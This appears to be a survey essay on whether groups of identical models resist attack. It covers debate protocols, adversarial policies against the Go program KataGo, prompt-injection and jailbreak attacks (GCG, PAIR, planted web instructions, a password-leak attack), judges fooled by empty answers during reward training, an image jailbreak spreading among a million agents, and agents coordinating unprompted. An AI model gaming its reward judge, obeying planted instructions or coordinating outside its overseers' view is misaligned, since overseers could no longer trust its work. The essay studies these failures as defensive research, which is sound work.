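A small fraction of all questions can still include every question that matters to one debate. If ε is 1% and questions about some narrow field make up 0.5% of all questions, Bob can overrule every answer in that field. Dai raised a similar problem about questions of whether a computer program ever stops. The answers relevant to one program are a tiny fraction of all such answers, so Bob could rewrite all of them and leave Alice with little evidence for her argument.

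Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε when there is often no independent source of correct answers. Irving suggested comparing ordinary judgments with those of larger, more expert teams that take more time. That would reveal mistakes caused by haste or ignorance, but not mistakes that every expert makes. He also suggested raising ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lowering it a little, which he admitted "isn't amazing". This sets ε as cautiously as useful progress allows, but doesn't measure how often people are wrong.

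The definition of "all questions" matters too. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally encounter, but debaters can steer towards strange questions that fall almost entirely within that 1%. People could then be wrong in nearly every debate even though the assumption about ordinary questions remained true. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people judge those questions well.

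*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves on the earlier guarantee, which held only on average over many questions, with a protocol that makes honesty the best policy on each individual question. Suppose Alice says that a claim is true because most of 99 published papers support it, and that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she has misreported at least 17 of her 66. Bob then has a better than one in four chance of exposing a lie by checking one of the 66 at random. If Alice relies on a bare majority of 50, she loses because Bob can object that a single error would overturn her conclusion.

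If the debate goes three levels deep, with the same odds at each level, one run exposes a false claim with a probability of at least 1/64. About 300 runs are enough to be 99% sure of exposing it, while checking every paper at every level would take nearly a million judgments. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use only human judgments and no other information about how people make them. But their proof uses human judgments as the standard of correctness. If people always overrate a certain kind of paper, Alice can build her case from such papers, and running the debate more often won't expose her.

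## More computation from one network: a Go program and reasoning models

Voting is only one way to combine many runs of a network. The Go program KataGo uses its network to look ahead from the current position, and a reasoning model writes out long reasoning before it answers. Both can run the same weights thousands of times to make a single decision. Researchers have attacked both while varying the number of runs, which comes close to testing whether a group of copies is harder to attack than one copy. The extra computation increased resistance to attack much more in the reasoning models than in KataGo, at least on tasks with clear rules.

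### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and a player captures the opponent's stones by surrounding them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo because it was the strongest publicly available Go program. Its network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. If KataGo plays from those probabilities without looking ahead, it is about as strong as a weak professional.

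Normally it also searches. It builds a tree of possible continuations, and each step of the search, or visit, walks down the tree and adds one new position for the network to evaluate. When it is KataGo's turn in the imagined game, the walk follows the move c with the highest value of

V̄(c) + α · π(c) · √(S − 1) / (1 + S(c)).

Here V̄(c) is the average of the network's estimates over all the positions examined beyond c, π(c) is the probability the network gave to c, and α is a constant. S is the number of positions examined from this point on, and S(c) is the number examined beyond c. The second term steers the search towards likely moves that it has examined little. The rule is reversed on the opponent's turns, so the walk is steered towards the replies that are worst for KataGo. When the search ends, KataGo usually plays the move it has examined most. Wang and colleagues estimate that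 KataGo plays better than any human with more than 128 visits per move.

KataGo learns in the same way as AlphaGo Zero, which Christiano compared to iterated amplification. An attack on KataGo while it is using search is therefore an attack on an amplified system.

### An opponent trained against the search

Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker who can run KataGo's network on any position but can't see its weights. They played a second, much smaller network against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained it only on its own moves. When this adversary searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary began by playing randomly against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions as it started to win. The researchers then raised KataGo's search in stages from one visit per move to 131,072.

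Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, then passed too, ending the game while it was ahead on points. A small amount of search largely fixed this weakness. When KataGo used eight visits per move, the adversary won only 15% of games, or 88% if it simulated KataGo's search as well as its network. At 32 visits it could no longer win. A vote among copies of KataGo without search could not have stopped the attack, because every copy would have the same weakness.

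Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and trained a new adversary. This adversary builds a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds the group with a ring, and the adversary surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Even without the rule about passing, KataGo lost all 1,000 games it played without search. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million, though the last two figures come from only 50 games each. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

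Researchers measure the adversary's training in GPU-days, each equal to one graphics processor running for a day. An early version of the adversary, which could beat KataGo at one visit, had taken 164 GPU-days. After about 750 GPU-days, the adversary won 65% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. So when KataGo used 4,096 times as much computation per move, the attack needed between four and five times as much training, or roughly 13% more for each doubling of the search. The search did multiply the difficulty of the attack, as Christiano wanted, but by a very small factor.

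People can carry out the attack too. One of Wang's colleagues, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's game records and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He still won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each. The adversary plays so badly that amateurs beat it.

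Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. Both programs have different weights from KataGo, so networks can share a weakness without being copies of each other.

### Why the search missed the capture

A search corrects a wrong estimate by reaching positions that the network evaluates correctly. It caught the premature pass easily because the loss came almost at once. With a ring of stones, the network keeps misjudging the position until the capture is close, so V̄ averages many estimates that share the same error. Those estimates also guide the search, so it is unlikely to explore the attacker's winning line while that line appears to favor the victim.

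The program can't try every sequence of moves either. If about 200 moves are legal at each turn, there are eight million sequences of three moves and more than two billion billion sequences of eight.

To see how much search would have helped, Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. KataGo chose a winning move in two of the ten with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000, and in eight with 500,000. More search helped on these fixed positions, but an adversary trained against more search set its traps earlier. KataGo's last chance to escape came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 for an adversary trained against less search. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

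Part of the apparent protection also came from a shortcut in the attack. The adversary normally predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not search, and these predictions became less accurate as KataGo searched more. An older version of the adversary lost many games for this reason, but won every game when it simulated the full search. Anyone who tests a defence against a fixed or simplified attacker is likely to overrate the defence.

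### Three defences and new attacks on each

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began defending against the attack by starting a small share of training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries against later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. For the first defence, they alternated nine rounds of attack and defence. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

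The table gives the win rates of adversaries trained or retrained against each program. The figures for 2022 and May 2023 are from Wang and colleagues.

| Program under attack | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
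| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | not given | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Both later adversaries started from the May 2023 adversary and improved on it, so the rise from 47% to 75% doesn't show that the extra training harmed KataGo. All the attacks in the table are variations on the ring. The variations look minor to a person, and an amateur can defend against practically all of them by capturing the small group inside. Apart from the transformer, which had received little training, every program lost to an adversary trained with at most 26% of the computation used to train the program.

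The transformer's defeat rules out the convolutional design as the cause of the weakness. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Tseng and colleagues report that a network combining the two designs is more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable. They suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program trains by playing only against itself. An opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may never steer the game towards positions that both misjudge, and a red team made of copies would have the same problem.

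More search stopped some of the new attacks. One adversary won 81% of games against the network from the nine-round defence at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. It needed slightly more than four times as much training computation to keep up when the search rose from 256 visits to 1,024, largely because each practice game took more computation. This is much closer to the multiplication Christiano wanted than the 13% per doubling in the original attack. But an attacker can choose among attacks, and another adversary still won 42% of games against the same network at 65,536 visits.

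These results are strong evidence against the idea that calling one network many times is enough to make it secure. They are weaker evidence against security amplification as Christiano defined it, because he never claimed that it would remove weaknesses that come from training. KataGo's blind spot for rings must be one of these, since no amateur has it.

### Reasoning models that think for longer

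A language model runs its network once for every word, or piece of a word, that it writes. A reasoning model that writes a thousand words of working therefore runs the same weights at least a thousand times, each time taking in the working so far. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether longer working makes a model harder to attack. They used OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models, without training them against the attacks in the tests. For each task, they plotted the attacker's success against both the attacker's resources and how much computation the model used for thinking.

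Some of the tasks were plain arithmetic. The prompt contained a problem and a marked passage that the model was told to ignore. The attacker wrote the passage to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. He could fill the passage with hundreds of examples of the wrong behaviour, in which case the length of the text measured his resources. He could also use another language model to write attacks and improve them over up to 25 attempts. With access to the model's internals, he could replace words with numerical inputs optimised to produce the answer he wanted.

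In many of these settings the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model thought for longer. The same happened when the model browsed a web page where the attacker had planted instructions to output "COMPROMISED". In a few cases the success rate rose at first, probably because the model needs some thinking to do what the attacker wants, such as multiplying the right answer by seven.

This is evidence against a broad version of the independence objection, that nothing built from one network can be safer than a single run of it. Suppose an attack works on 60% of quick answers but only 1% of answers reached after long reasoning. A majority vote among many quick answers would almost always fail, but a single answer reached after long reasoning would fail only 1% of the time. Longer reasoning can help because later steps can correct earlier ones, whereas a vote on the same input only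 counts the answers. The narrower version of the objection still holds, because an attack that does work despite long reasoning will work on every copy that reasons for equally long.

More thinking did not help against requests for forbidden information when the attacker could keep rewording them. The attacking model often found a wording that left it unclear whether answering would break the rules, and human graders also disagreed about such cases. Zaremba and colleagues compare the reasoning model to a judge, who may apply a clear law better with more time but cannot fix a vague one. They also built an attack that tries to make the model think less.

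### Later tests of longer thinking

Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, when they forced the models to think for longer. They also pointed out that the earlier experiments assumed the attacker could not see the models' reasoning. When the attacker could see it, longer thinking consistently made the models less robust.

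A simple calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose each step of working has a one in a thousand chance of revealing something the attacker wants. The attacker's chance of success is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. A correct final answer doesn't help once the attacker has read the working. Wu and Xiang say that hiding the working is only a partial remedy, because attackers may be able to extract it and because some models use tools while they reason. If a model sends an e-mail partway through its reasoning, it can't take the e-mail back, even if it later corrects the mistake.

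*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesizes that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. Across several models and kinds of attack, extra computation consistently added more robustness to models that were already more robust, and differences in model size did not explain the result. The benefit appeared even against some image attacks by attackers with full access to the model.

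KataGo fits this pattern loosely. Search made the original ring attack only slightly harder, but it made one later attack much harder after nine rounds of defensive training. If the pattern holds more widely, extra computation is a poor substitute for a robust starting model, as Christiano suspected of security amplification.

### Every evaluation includes the attack

Reasoning models can change the question they are working on, an advantage over KataGo that may explain much of the difference in results. When a passage demands the answer 42, a model can consider in its working whether its instructions allow it to obey that passage. KataGo's search can only use the network to estimate which moves are likely and who is winning in each new position. It can't use the network to work out how many moves the opponent needs to capture the ring, which a beginner could do by counting.

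Christiano's amplification also allows new questions, but it can give each copy only part of the input. Neither KataGo nor the reasoning models in these experiments did that. Every position in KataGo's search is a whole board, including the ring, and the attacker's text stays in the reasoning model's context throughout its reasoning.

When Wang and colleagues altered one or two stones to break the ring, leaving the state of the game almost the same, the estimates of many KataGo networks changed dramatically. This hints at how a partial view of the board might affect a network's estimates. A copy that saw only half the board would have no ring to misjudge, but it also couldn't tell whether the stones were surrounded. The copies would have to share enough information to work out the danger without recreating the pattern that causes the error.

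## Panels of identical language models as checkers

KataGo and the reasoning models used extra computation to improve a single decision. Developers can also use it for checking, with one copy of a language model writing an answer and other copies deciding whether to release it. Christiano's voting agents could not reach a majority when each proposed a different good plan. Checkers avoid this problem because each only has to accept or reject a given answer.

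*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) describes sampling several solutions to the same problem from one model and taking the most common answer. This improved results across model sizes, and answers that more samples agreed on tended to be more accurate.

### Approval by k of n checkers

Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, propose a panel of n identical checkers. A generator writes an output, and each checker votes to approve or reject it. If at least k approve, the system releases the output. Otherwise the generator writes a new one and the panel votes again. The checkers differ only in their random draws. They don't see each other's votes, which should prevent groupthink.

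If a checker approves a particular output with probability a, the panel passes it with probability

P(a) = Σ C(n, i) aⁱ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i checkers out of n. Let b be the share of the generator's outputs that are bad, and let a_b and a_g be the approval rates of bad and good outputs. The share of released outputs that are bad is then

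b·P(a_b) / [b·P(a_b) + (1 − b)·P(a_g)].

The denominator of this fraction is the chance that any one output passes. If writing an output takes one unit of compute and each check takes c units, each attempt takes 1 + nc units, and each released output takes an average of 1 + nc divided by the chance of passing. A strict panel uses a lot of compute partly because it rejects more outputs, so the generator has to write more of them.

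Watts and Sokol choose n and k by estimating these rates from a sample of outputs, trying many combinations, and taking the one that meets a target failure rate and uses the least compute. The fraction k/n should lie between the approval rates for bad and good outputs. Suppose checkers approve good outputs 90% of the time and bad ones 60% of the time, and the panel requires 75% approval. With 20 checkers, a bad output passes about 13% of the time. With 100 checkers, it passes about 0.1% of the time, while a good one almost always passes. If the panel required only a simple majority, a large panel would nearly always approve the bad output too.

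Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as computation increases, provided that the output with the highest approval rate is safe. This holds even if good outputs are not more common than bad ones.

### Two small experiments

In the first experiment, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem and then received a scripted reply insisting on a wrong answer. Its final answer was wrong in 62 of 100 runs. Checkers running the same model received only the problem and the final answer, not the misleading reply. They approved 73% of the right answers and 21% of the wrong ones. With a panel of six, 15.6% of 1,000 released answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of using no checkers.

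The second experiment used a customer service bot built on GPT-3.5 that was supposed to keep a password secret. One attack prompt made it reveal the password in 11 of 50 runs. The checkers, from the same model family, approved 95% of the safe replies and 18% of the leaks. Six checkers voted on each reply, and 3.2% of 1,000 released replies still leaked the password.

Watts and Sokol say that both panels required four approvals out of six, but with that threshold their formula predicts failure rates of about 3.7% and 0.4%. Their published predictions, 15.5% and 2.2%, fit a requirement of three approvals, as do the results. Watts and Sokol's 2024 version probably counted disapprovals, which would explain the mismatch, because rejecting an output after four disapprovals out of six is the same as requiring three approvals. If so, a stricter panel of the same size could have done considerably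 better.

They also estimate that a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost 109 times as much as using no checkers in the first task and 160 times as much in the second. These figures are hard to believe because they come from samples of only 100 and 50 outputs. Suppose one output in a thousand is bad in a way that every checker approves. A sample of 100 would contain no such output about nine times in ten. But no panel, however large, could bring the failure rate below about one in a thousand.

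### What the condition requires of each input

The proof holds only if the most approved output for the given input is safe. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee this when the number of possible outputs is enormous. Each of their experiments used a single input, so the results provide little evidence about other inputs. An attacker will look for an input on which some bad output gets more approval than any good one.

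Suppose an attacker finds an input on which each checker approves a bad output 95% of the time and a good output 90% of the time, and the generator writes a bad output once in a hundred attempts. A panel of 100 checkers that requires 75 approvals passes nearly everything, so about 1% of released outputs are bad, the same as without the panel. If the panel requires all 100 approvals, about 69% of released outputs are bad, and the generator has to write nearly 12,000 outputs for each one released. No approval threshold reduces the share of bad outputs below what it would be without checkers.

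In the password experiment, the checkers read the attacker's prompt as well as the bot's reply, so the attacker could have tried to influence them too. Watts and Sokol chose their prompt because it fooled the generator. An adaptive attacker would keep searching until he found a prompt that also made the checkers approve the leak.

### Why random draws change the wording more than the verdict

Critics of such panels may be claiming that copies make the same mistakes, that one input can defeat every copy, or that a compromised copy will pass the attack on to others. These claims need different evidence. Copies that make the same mistakes on ordinary questions may still be hard to attack, and an input that defeats every copy that receives it does not affect copies that never receive it.

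Random draws might seem to answer the claim about shared mistakes. Developers control how much the draws matter with a setting called temperature. Suppose a checker gives a one-word verdict, and the model's score for "approve" exceeds its score for "reject" by z. At temperature T, it approves with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)).

With z = 2, the checker approves more than 99.99% of the time at a temperature of 0.2, 88% at 1, and 60% at 5. A higher temperature moves the probability towards one half but never past it, so the majority verdict of a large panel is the same at every temperature. Temperature also can't change which of two outputs the checkers approve more often. Sampling can show how strongly the model favours approval, which is useful to a panel with a well-chosen threshold, but it can't correct a model that favours the wrong verdict.

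Checkers that reason before voting can differ more, because a word sampled at random early on can change the rest of the reasoning. But different reasoning may still lead to the same verdict. Suppose the customer service bot hints at its password. One checker may write that the bot politely refused, and another that the password doesn't appear in the reply. Both approve the leak because neither noticed the hint.

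In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that models repeat across random samples. They counted an error as self-consistent if a model's usual answer was wrong and 15 random samples all matched it in meaning. In larger Qwen and Llama models, other errors were much rarer, but self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. In one Llama model, a method that looks for disagreement between samples did worse than guessing at detecting self-consistent errors, though it detected other errors well.

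Reasoning seems to make copies' mistakes more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, using the same weights in both modes and taking eight samples per problem. On hard science questions with four options, two wrong answers from the smaller model matched 65% of the time without reasoning and 77% with it. If the model had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched 33% of the time. The matching rate rose with reasoning in all ten pairings of a model with a dataset.

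Reasoning is still worth having, because with it the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell by a factor of 2.7 on average. But the mistakes that remain are harder to outvote. Giving more weight to confident answers didn't reliably beat a plain vote in any of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and dataset that Althoubi tested.

These experiments are good evidence that copies make the same mistakes, but they tested models answering questions without an attacker. They also show why agreement between copies can mislead people who rely on it. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends treating unanimous agreement in new or ambiguous situations as a possible warning sign.

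### Judges that accept empty answers

Language models also judge answers during the training of other models, and this can reward the model in training for exploiting the judge's weaknesses. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report finding such a weakness by accident while training a model with rewards from Qwen2.5-72B, an open model that compared each answer with a correct reference answer. The model in training stopped solving problems and produced stock opening phrases instead. On new questions, the judge marked about 90% of these empty responses as correct. Dai expected reinforcement learning to find this kind of flaw in the ratings by chance.

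Zhao and colleagues then tested ten empty answers, such as bare punctuation and phrases that announce a solution without giving one, on twelve judges and five sets of questions. LLaMA3-70B accepted them 81% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 67%, GPT-4o 15%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12% and OpenAI's o1 6%. But GPT-4o accepted one of the answers on 54% of school arithmetic questions, and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted another on 58% of a set of harder maths questions. The same few answers fooled models from several companies, though newer judges may do better.

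The judges ran at temperature zero, which removes randomness from sampling, so adding identical copies at the same setting would not help when a judge accepted an empty answer.

Zhao and colleagues also had four of the judges reason step by step, took five samples at a temperature of 0.2, and used the majority verdict. The table shows how often the judges accepted an empty answer, averaged over the ten empty answers.

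| Judge | General questions, single verdict | General questions, reasoning and vote | School arithmetic, single verdict | School arithmetic, reasoning and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51% | 5% | 88% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9% | 35% | 13% | 88% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 66% | 43% | 83% | 97% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 55% | 31% | 79% | 78% |

The test changed the reasoning and the voting together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the vote. Most of the change probably came from the reasoning, because a judge that answers in one word at temperature zero gives its more likely verdict, and a vote among samples of that judge would usually give the same one. Reasoning also made results worse in several cases, though it usually helped in the arithmetic experiments of Zaremba and colleagues. A panel's designer therefore can't assume that longer reasoning will make its members harder to fool.

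Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution, ignoring the answer they are supposed to mark. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate on school arithmetic fell from 88% to zero. On a set of open-ended questions, it fell only from 62% to 50%. Judges also often need to see such questions to mark the answers fairly. On arithmetic, though, removing the question eliminated an error that remained after a vote of five.

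Retraining the judge worked even better. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples of empty answers to a small model's training data, and the resulting judge accepted the ten test answers only 0.1% of the time, even though none of the ten was in that data. But an attacker facing the new judge would search for new answers, and more answers that fool an unprotected judge are easy to find. A search for phrases similar to the original ones found several that fooled GPT-4o, including one that worked on half of the school arithmetic questions.

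### One image in a population of copies

A checker that only votes can't pass an attack to the other checkers, but many systems let copies send each other messages. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated up to a million agents built on LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads both text and images. Each agent had its own personality, a record of recent chats and an album of images. In every round, the agents paired up, and one agent in each pair sent the other a question and an image from its album. The recipient added the image to its own album.

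Gu and colleagues used full access to the model to design an image that agents would tend to choose and send on, and that would tend to make them respond with a specified harmful text. In the largest simulation, nearly all of the million agents produced the harmful text within 27 to 31 rounds. To save computation, the researchers started that simulation with the image in 1,024 albums. Their formula suggests that starting with one album would have added about 14 rounds.

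The agents generated text without random sampling, so they differed only in their personalities, albums and chats. In smaller simulations of 256 agents with more varied conversations, the image still reached nearly all of them by round 24. This is stronger evidence than the judging experiments provide that one input can defeat almost every copy, even when the copies see it in different contexts. However, the model is old, the attacker had full access to its weights, and attempts to spread an attack through written instructions infected no agents.

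An agent can also pass an attack on without being defeated by it. In some failed attacks, which were limited to smaller changes to the image, the image kept spreading from album to album but the agents mostly stopped producing the exact harmful text. Changes in their conversations seem to have weakened its effect on what they wrote without stopping them from sending it.

Gu and colleagues describe the spread with a model like those used for infectious diseases. Let c be the share of agents carrying the image, β the chance that a carrier passes it to an agent without it when sending a question, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. The share of carriers changes each round by

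βc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

The division by two is there because only half the agents send questions in a round. The attack dies out if β is at most 2γ. For example, if senders pass the image on in 80% of such chats, carriers must lose it at a rate of at least 40% per round for the attack to die out. An attack that works on every copy can therefore still fail to spread if the system clears memories often enough or limits what one copy can send to another.

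Agents outside such simulations may also find unplanned ways to communicate. Gradient Institute has since described agents in training and testing at leading AI companies that were each meant to work alone but found one another and began to coordinate without being told to. This suggests that designers can't assume copies will stay isolated, though it isn't evidence that an attack spread between them.

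Watts and Sokol's checkers avoid this danger as long as they vote separately. Christiano's three agents talk before they vote, and amplification depends on copies answering each other's questions. His scheme therefore can't eliminate communication between copies, so it has to restrict what their messages can contain.

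## Voting over randomly altered inputs

Random draws inside a checker seldom change its verdict, but a designer can also randomly alter the input to each copy. If every copy gets a slightly different version, an attack that depends on exact details may fail on most of them. There is a proof that voting over such versions makes a single network safer against small changes to images, and this is the clearest case in which identical copies gain security.

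### Noisy copies of an image

An attacker can usually make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing pixels so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, protect a classifier by adding different random noise to each of many copies of the image, running the same network on every copy, and taking the most common answer. The noise shifts each pixel value, which ranges from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

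They proved that an attacker can't change the most probable answer with any alteration smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

p_A is the probability that the network gives its most likely answer on a noisy version of the image, and p_B is the probability that it gives the runner-up. Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. R is a distance between images, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

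With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. An attacker limited to changes of this size could change one number in the image by 163 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or a thousand numbers by about 5 each. None of these changes would alter the most probable answer, even if the attacker knew the network and the method completely.

The proof works because noise makes the probability of each answer change gradually as the image changes. That probability is an average over a wide neighbourhood of images, and two similar images have almost the same neighbourhood, even if the network gives them different answers without noise. Cohen and colleagues worked out which network's probability of giving its original answer would fall fastest as the image changes. With two categories, that probability is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ) after a change of size d. In the example,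 this lower bound falls from 90% to 75% at a distance of 0.3 and reaches 50% at 0.64.

The same idea applies to any group of copies. Let t be a random alteration of the input, and let

p̄(x) = E_t[p(t(x))]

be the failure probability of one copy, averaged over the alterations. If each copy draws its own alteration, the copies fail independently on a given x, each with probability p̄(x). The formula for a majority vote then holds with p̄ in place of p. An input that always defeats the network can have p = 1 and still have a p̄ far below one half, because most altered versions of it are harmless.

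Adding copies helps much less than adding noise. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the defender has to estimate it from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all agree, p_A is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which guarantees a radius of 1.23 when σ = 0.5. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius is 1.91, so using a hundred times as many copies increases it by only about half.

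### The price of the guarantee

Cohen and colleagues tested their method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the vote labels correctly and whose guarantee extends at least that far.

| Radius | Noise (σ) | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unattacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
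| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

For comparison, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used an ordinary network that labelled 78% of images correctly. More noise allows a larger radius but also hides details that the network needs.

The largest radius in the table covers only small changes. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours contains about 150,000 numbers, so a distance of 3, spread evenly, changes each number by about 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who can put a sticker on a road sign or submit a different picture. Cohen and colleagues also proved that p_A and p_B alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, so a better guarantee requires a network that is more robust to noise or more information about the network.

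### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to text in *SmoothLLM*. They wanted to stop jailbreaks, prompts that make a model produce material its developers trained it to refuse. In one well-known attack, GCG, a program searches for a string of apparent gibberish that, when added to the end of a forbidden request, makes the model comply.

These strings worked on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama-2, two open models. But for some kinds of random change, altering a tenth of the characters in the string reduced the success rate to below 1%.

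SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes q% of the characters in each. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt because the location of an attack is unknown. The model answers every copy, a classifier marks each answer as a jailbreak or not, and the system returns a random answer from the majority. If most of the answers are jailbreaks, the system returns one of them, even though a classifier reliable enough to count them could have blocked them all.

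With two copies of the prompt and 10% of the characters in each replaced, GCG's success rate fell from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama-2. With more than six copies, it fell below 1% on both. But the method also made ordinary answers less accurate. Changing 5% of the characters and using 20 copies lowered Llama-2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 76.7% to 70.3%.

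GCG needs about 256,000 calls to a model to produce one adversarial string, while SmoothLLM typically needs at most 20 to answer a prompt. Robey and colleagues argue that the defence therefore takes far less computation than the attack. But the attacker only has to produce a string once, while the defender makes extra calls for every prompt, including harmless ones. With 20 altered copies of each prompt, the defender's extra calls exceed 256,000 after about 13,500 prompts.

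The guarantee also assumes that an attack string always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. Under this assumption, one can calculate the chance α that an altered copy resists the attack, and the majority formula then gives the chance that the group resists. If α is 80%, a group of ten resists 99.4% of the time, counting ties as safe. If α is 40%, the group resists only 37% of the time, slightly less often than one altered copy.

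Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that the assumption rarely holds. As more characters change, an attack's success rate falls gradually instead of dropping to zero. In one of their tests on Llama-2, the fitted rate after k changes was

0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which is about 4% after six changes and levels off at 1.3%. They therefore assume only that a string with at least k changes succeeds with probability at most ε.

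This is more realistic, but ε is estimated from success rates averaged over many strings. As with the misread log lines, the average can be low even when a few strings work on almost every altered copy, and an attacker will choose those strings.

### Attacks that survive rewording

Some jailbreaks use ordinary language instead of gibberish. In an attack called PAIR, one language model keeps rewriting a request, for instance as fiction, until another model complies. Robey and colleagues found that SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4.

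*JailbreakBench* (2024) includes a prompt-based attack improved by random search. The attack succeeded 90% of the time on undefended Llama-2 and 78% on undefended GPT-4. On models protected by SmoothLLM, prompts developed against the undefended models succeeded 0% of the time on Llama-2, 4% on GPT-3.5, 56% on GPT-4 and 68% on Vicuna. Robey and colleagues had reported near-zero success for a random-search attack from the same research, so the result must depend heavily on the model or the details of the test.

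*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested SmoothLLM and five other defences on six open models, using 100 jailbreak prompts collected from public sources. It argues that fluent jailbreaks fall outside SmoothLLM's guarantee because they depend on the meaning of the whole prompt, which spelling mistakes leave mostly intact. In one of its case studies, random character changes made attacks more successful.

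A vote can have this effect whenever an attack works on more than half of the altered copies. Scoring may also contribute. Robey and colleagues found that models often replied that heavily altered prompts were meaningless, and that some automatic judges counted those replies as jailbreaks. Pratap and colleagues did not tune their prompts against the defences, so an attacker who did might succeed even more often.

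Other defences alter the wording instead of the characters. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes a vote over rewritten prompts, including paraphrases, summaries and translations, and reports a better balance between safety and usefulness than rival defences. Rewriting is a sensible way to remove gibberish, and a summary may also remove a distracting story. But the rewrites are meant to preserve the meaning, so a persuasive bad argument may survive them.

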